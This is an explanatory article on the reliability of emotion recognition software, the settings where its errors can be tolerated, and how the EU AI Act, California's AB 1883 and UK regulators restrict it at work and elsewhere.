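The evidence that monitoring damages health is mostly about monitoring in general, not emotion recognition. The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* reports a strong link between non-stop tracking and poor mental health. But tracking takes many forms, and employers who track their staff constantly may also set harder targets or pay less, so the link does not show how much harm emotion recognition adds. The psychologist Tara Behrend told reporters that constantly feeling watched can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout. InternetUA reports that about 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey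 opposed emotion recognition at work.

Pannini and Benassi found that sentiment analysis was a source of considerable stress in call centres, but that feelings about the software were less negative where agents could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Workplaces that let agents appeal may also be better in other ways, so the appeals may not explain the difference. Still, letting agents appeal is cheap and would catch some of the false alarms in the example above. In many call centres, management consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the software.

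### Which uses can live with the errors

These systems are easiest to justify when the person whose emotion is analysed controls the software, or when a mistake does little harm. Seeing AI is a good example of the second case. A blind user who hears from the app that a friend is smiling can weigh this against the friend's voice and everything else they know, and ignore the app when it seems wrong. No employer or company acts on the result. The friend has not agreed to the analysis, but a sighted person would see the same smile.

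Robots that teach social behaviour to autistic children can also tolerate mistakes. The roboticist Ayanna Howard has used a modified version of Microsoft's expression software for this, and when the robot detects an "angry" face, it changes its movements to calm things down. If the child was only concentrating, the change was unnecessary. Howard told Scientific American that a system can be right "maybe not all the time but more than random". Beating chance is a fair standard for this use, but meeting it does not show that the children learn more. Testing that would require a trial comparing the same robot with and without emotion recognition. Autistic children may also use their faces differently, so the system's accuracy should be compared with random guessing on their faces, not on a standard test set.

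In clinical research, software could measure facial movement or speech the same way across hundreds of recorded interviews, which would be expensive to do with human coders. Researchers comparing two groups of patients can accept many individual errors as long as the errors affect both groups equally. Screening individuals is much riskier, because speech-based depression detectors do much worse on speakers who were not in their training data. Most people in a general population also don't have depression, so most alarms would be false.

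Driver monitoring has a clear purpose, and researchers can check whether it reduces accidents. Tiredness has fairly direct outward signs, such as closing eyes, so detecting it requires no theory of emotion. A false alarm annoys the driver only briefly, although drivers may start to ignore a device that beeps too often. The case for monitoring is weaker when the aim is to detect anger, because that depends on inferring feelings from faces, which is doubtful. The case also no longer holds when the recordings go to an employer, who can use them to discipline the driver.

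Researchers most often mention better spoken dialogue as a benefit. A voice system that detects rising irritation could stop repeating its menu and connect the caller to a person, and CX Today agrees that a fast route to a skilled agent could help. The system needs to recognise only the emotion a listener would perceive, and the worst result of a false alarm is that a calm caller reaches a human too soon. Benchmark scores for emotion recognition don't measure whether callers benefit, but developers could test this directly by giving half of them the ordinary system and comparing how many in each group solve their problem.

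Employers who want to look after their staff may not need emotion recognition. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, tried to detect stress after calls among 18 agents in a South Korean city government's call centre. For a month, the agents wore Fitbit trackers and sat beside carbon dioxide and temperature sensors. According to NYU's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, call duration, type of inquiry and agents' typed notes were among the strongest predictors of stress. Eighteen people in one office are too few to be conclusive, but a call centre already has these records and can use them to offer a break after a long complaint, without analysing anyone's voice.

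Barrett told Scientific American that systems combining many people's reactions will be more accurate than those that judge individuals, because being slightly better than chance adds up over a large group. Suppose a system recognises 70% of happy faces and wrongly calls 30% of the others happy. If 50% of visitors to stand A and 30% of visitors to stand B are happy, it will label 50% of visitors happy at A and 42% at B. With 1,000 visitors at each stand, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 8 points, so the system can identify the stand with more happy visitors even though it misjudges three visitors in ten.

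Averaging removes only random errors. Some networks misclassify older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. With such a network, a stand that attracts mostly older people will look less popular than it is, however many visitors pass the cameras. Companies that compare audiences therefore need to know whether the error rates are the same for each audience. Even if they are, visitors can object that they did not consent to the analysis.

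## What do laws now forbid or require?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed rules on emotion recognition. It bans the software in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and allows it elsewhere under conditions, most of which start in December 2027. California has also passed a workplace ban. Britain has no specific law, but its data protection regulator has warned companies about the technology.

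### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that software derives from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, posture or heart rate. The rhythm of someone's typing also counts, but the words they type do not, so the definition covers a program that infers a bad mood from how someone hits the keys but not an add-on that rates the sentiment of workplace messages.

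This boundary is hard to apply to speech. Much of what speech networks detect can be detected from the words alone, so a vendor could transcribe calls, rate the transcripts for emotion and argue that it no longer uses biometric data. The consequences for the caller would be much the same. Courts might not accept this argument, because the transcript comes from a recording of the voice.

Developers might also argue that their data are not biometric, since averages of pitch and loudness may not identify anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if they can identify a particular person. The AI Act's own definition drops that condition, but under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. The European Commission seems to reject the developers'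 argument, since it holds that call-centre software is covered whether or not it is meant to identify the customer.

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also take a broad view of emotion, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude". The definition excludes pain and fatigue because the Act treats them as physical states, so it does not cover a camera that detects drowsy drivers. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster tracks how often its news presenters smile. The definition would apply if the broadcaster inferred from the smiles that the presenters were happy. This is the same distinction as that between a facial action unit and an emotion label.

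### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling, supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025).

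In *Recital 44*, lawmakers gave as their reasons "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such software and its limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotions from faces. They also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, which makes it easier for an intrusive system to harm people.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets the ban. They are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But for now they are the best guide to borderline cases. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists several banned uses in *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), and the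 European Commission's *Biometrics* page covers most of the permitted ones.

| Use | Treatment in the EU |
|---|---|
| Webcams and voice software track call-centre agents' anger | Banned |
| Software rates the emotional tone of staff in video meetings | Banned |
| A supermarket's cameras track whether its employees are happy | Banned |
| Call-centre software detects anger in customers' voices | Allowed, high-risk |
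| Cameras at a concert look for an aggressive mood in the crowd | Allowed, high-risk |
| Police body cameras flag an "aggressive posture" | Allowed, high-risk |
| A smart watch tells its wearer what mood they are in | Allowed, high-risk |
| A car detects that its driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition |
| A program rates the sentiment of typed messages | Not emotion recognition |

The ban also covers recruitment and probation, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. An employer in the EU therefore can't use software that infers emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews. Software that scores personality is harder to classify, because the Act treats personality traits under biometric categorisation rather than emotion. The Act does separately class recruitment software as high-risk.

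The medical and safety exceptions look narrow. Recital 44 limits them to systems sold "strictly" for those reasons and gives therapy as its example, so an employer can't easily claim a medical purpose for checking whether staff are cheerful. The guidelines also allow staff to use emotion recognition for their own training, as long as the results don't reach the people who make personnel decisions.

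A call centre may analyse a customer's voice for anger but not an agent's, so its software has to separate the two voices. Showing agents an icon when they sound tired, like the coffee cup at MetLife, might be lawful because tiredness is not an emotion, but showing one when they sound unfriendly probably would not be. The most important gap may be that the guidelines' call-centre examples do not clearly forbid employers from scoring agents by how angry their customers sound, which involves inferring the customers' emotions. The software's mistakes would still harm the agents, as the example of 200 calls per agent showed.

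The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also applies Article 5's bans to general-purpose AI systems, and expects providers not to release ones that are reasonably likely to be used in banned ways. A manager who uploads a recorded meeting to a multimodal language model and asks who sounded resentful would violate the ban on emotion recognition, even though nobody sold the model for that purpose.

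### Duties for every other use

Outside work and education, the law classes emotion recognition as "high-risk". Providers must therefore manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which they must state in the instructions. Some organisations that use such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

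These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new start date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Lawmakers said that the technical standards and the national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

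The accuracy duty has a bigger problem than delay, because the Act does not specify what an emotion recogniser must be accurate about. A network can match observers' ratings well and the speakers' own ratings hardly at all, as WavLM did for arousal on the MuSE monologues. A vendor could report the better figure and satisfy a regulator who did not ask whose ratings it was based on. Standards could fix this by requiring vendors to state whether they measured felt, expressed or perceived emotion, and on which people.

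The bias duty creates a different difficulty, because checking error rates by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a narrow permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. Age and gender do not count as sensitive data, so companies already had more freedom to test for the large errors on older faces.

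Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people they analyse, a duty that was not postponed, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that sold it. A bank that analyses its callers has to tell them, but the AI Act does not require it to get their consent. The GDPR may still require a legal basis for the analysis. People who use AI privately are exempt, so a blind person whose phone reports that a friend is smiling doesn't have to tell the friend, although the app's maker still has duties.

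### Has anyone been penalised?

The fine for breaking the workplace ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2025, but in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under Article 5.

Part of the explanation may be that responsibility is split among regulators. Ireland's draft law, for example, makes the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for enforcing the ban on emotion recognition in employment, and gives other bans to the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority. A regulator that mainly handles disputes over pay and dismissal may have little experience of inspecting neural networks. Workers also can't easily complain about an analysis they can't see, as the call-centre agents in Pannini and Benassi's survey found.

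Data protection law has had more effect so far than the AI Act. Hungary's regulator used the GDPR to fine Budapest Bank in 2022, before the Act existed. Such cases are still possible because the Act leaves the GDPR in place, so a use that the Act allows can still be unlawful under the GDPR.

### California's AB 1883

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Assembly Bill 1883 and three other laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026), a trade article published two days later, treats the bill as if it were still pending.

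California's AB 1883 stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual employee's emotional state. It also bans collecting neural data, meaning measurements of activity in an employee's nervous system. The law applies to both public and private employers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*. Employers may still use cameras, time-tracking and other surveillance, and HR Dive notes that the law allows the tools for safety. It exempts aircraft, defence and federal-contract work.

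The penalty is up to $500 per violation, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. If each monitored employee counted as one violation, a call centre with 200 agents would risk a $100,000 penalty, far less than the EU's maximum. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, since California laws generally start on the first day of the following year unless they set another date (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*).

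It is less clear whether employees can sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) states that they can, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that a Senate committee removed that right. The Hospital Association is probably correct, because it identifies the amendment, and the summary that mentions lawsuits describes an earlier version of the bill. If so, enforcement would depend on the state's Labor Commissioner.

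The April version of the bill would also have banned inferences from the way employees walk, and nearly all facial recognition except for unlocking devices and doors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). Legislators then narrowed it to emotion and neural data. HRKatha, a human resources publication, reports that the debate centred on how to ban unreliable emotion detection without restricting surveillance used for safety. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a wider bill on AI at work.

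Employers' groups still opposed the final version. The Farm Bureau complained that it severely restrained safety and management tools such as productivity monitoring. That was a fair objection to the April text, but the final law leaves ordinary monitoring alone. Supporters saw the law as part of a wider effort. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's federation of labour unions, said the four laws would ensure human oversight and limit surveillance, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

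California's ban is narrower than the EU's in some ways and possibly wider in one. It protects employees but not students, and it places no duties on companies that analyse customers. Because it targets the emotional state of an individual, a tool that reports only a team's average mood might be allowed. But none of the published summaries limits the ban to biometric data. If the law has no such limit, it could bar employers from rating the mood of staff messages, which the EU's ban allows.

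### Britain and other US states

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations in October 2022 to assess the risks to the public before using emotion analysis. It said it had not yet seen any such technology that satisfied data protection law, and that there was a risk of discrimination. The warning does not ban emotion analysis, but it puts the burden on companies to show that their use is fair and proportionate. Big Brother Watch complained to the same regulator about Network Rail's station cameras.

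Other US states have gone less far than California. According to HRKatha, Illinois limits AI analysis of video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition. These rules cover some emotion recognition in hiring, but not the monitoring of staff after they are hired.

### Comparing bans, accuracy rules and notice

Of these approaches, only a ban in particular settings would still protect people if the software became accurate. Accurate scores would still invade workers' privacy and make them put on emotions for the software. But such a ban also blocks uses that staff might welcome, and it gives no protection outside those settings.

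The science alone does not easily justify the EU's decision to ban emotion recognition on a bank's employees but not on its customers, since it is equally unreliable on both. The distinction must rest on the imbalance of power, because a customer can hang up more easily than an agent can resign. That is a reasonable argument for treating shops and offices differently. But someone facing a police officer with a body camera has less power than most employees, and the Commission classes emotion recognition in that setting as high-risk, not banned. Lawmakers may have thought that the police sometimes need such tools for safety, but Recital 44's doubts about reliability apply fully when a false alarm could lead to an arrest. The EU has to keep its list of banned practices under review, so this could change.

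Accuracy requirements address wrong guesses and unequal errors between groups, but they work only if the test resembles the real use. Where anger is rare, as among the bank's callers in the earlier example, most flags can be wrong. A regulator would therefore need to see what share of flags are correct where the company uses the system, broken down by group, as well as a benchmark score. Even then, accuracy does not protect a frightened borrower from a lender who wants to exploit that fear, and it may help the lender.

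Giving people notice deals with secrecy, which was the main fault in the Budapest case. It costs the least of the three and gives people a chance to object or leave. It helps much less when they have no real alternative, like the passengers at Network Rail's ticket barriers. Even with notice, people can't tell whether the software judged them correctly unless the company lets them see the result and challenge it.
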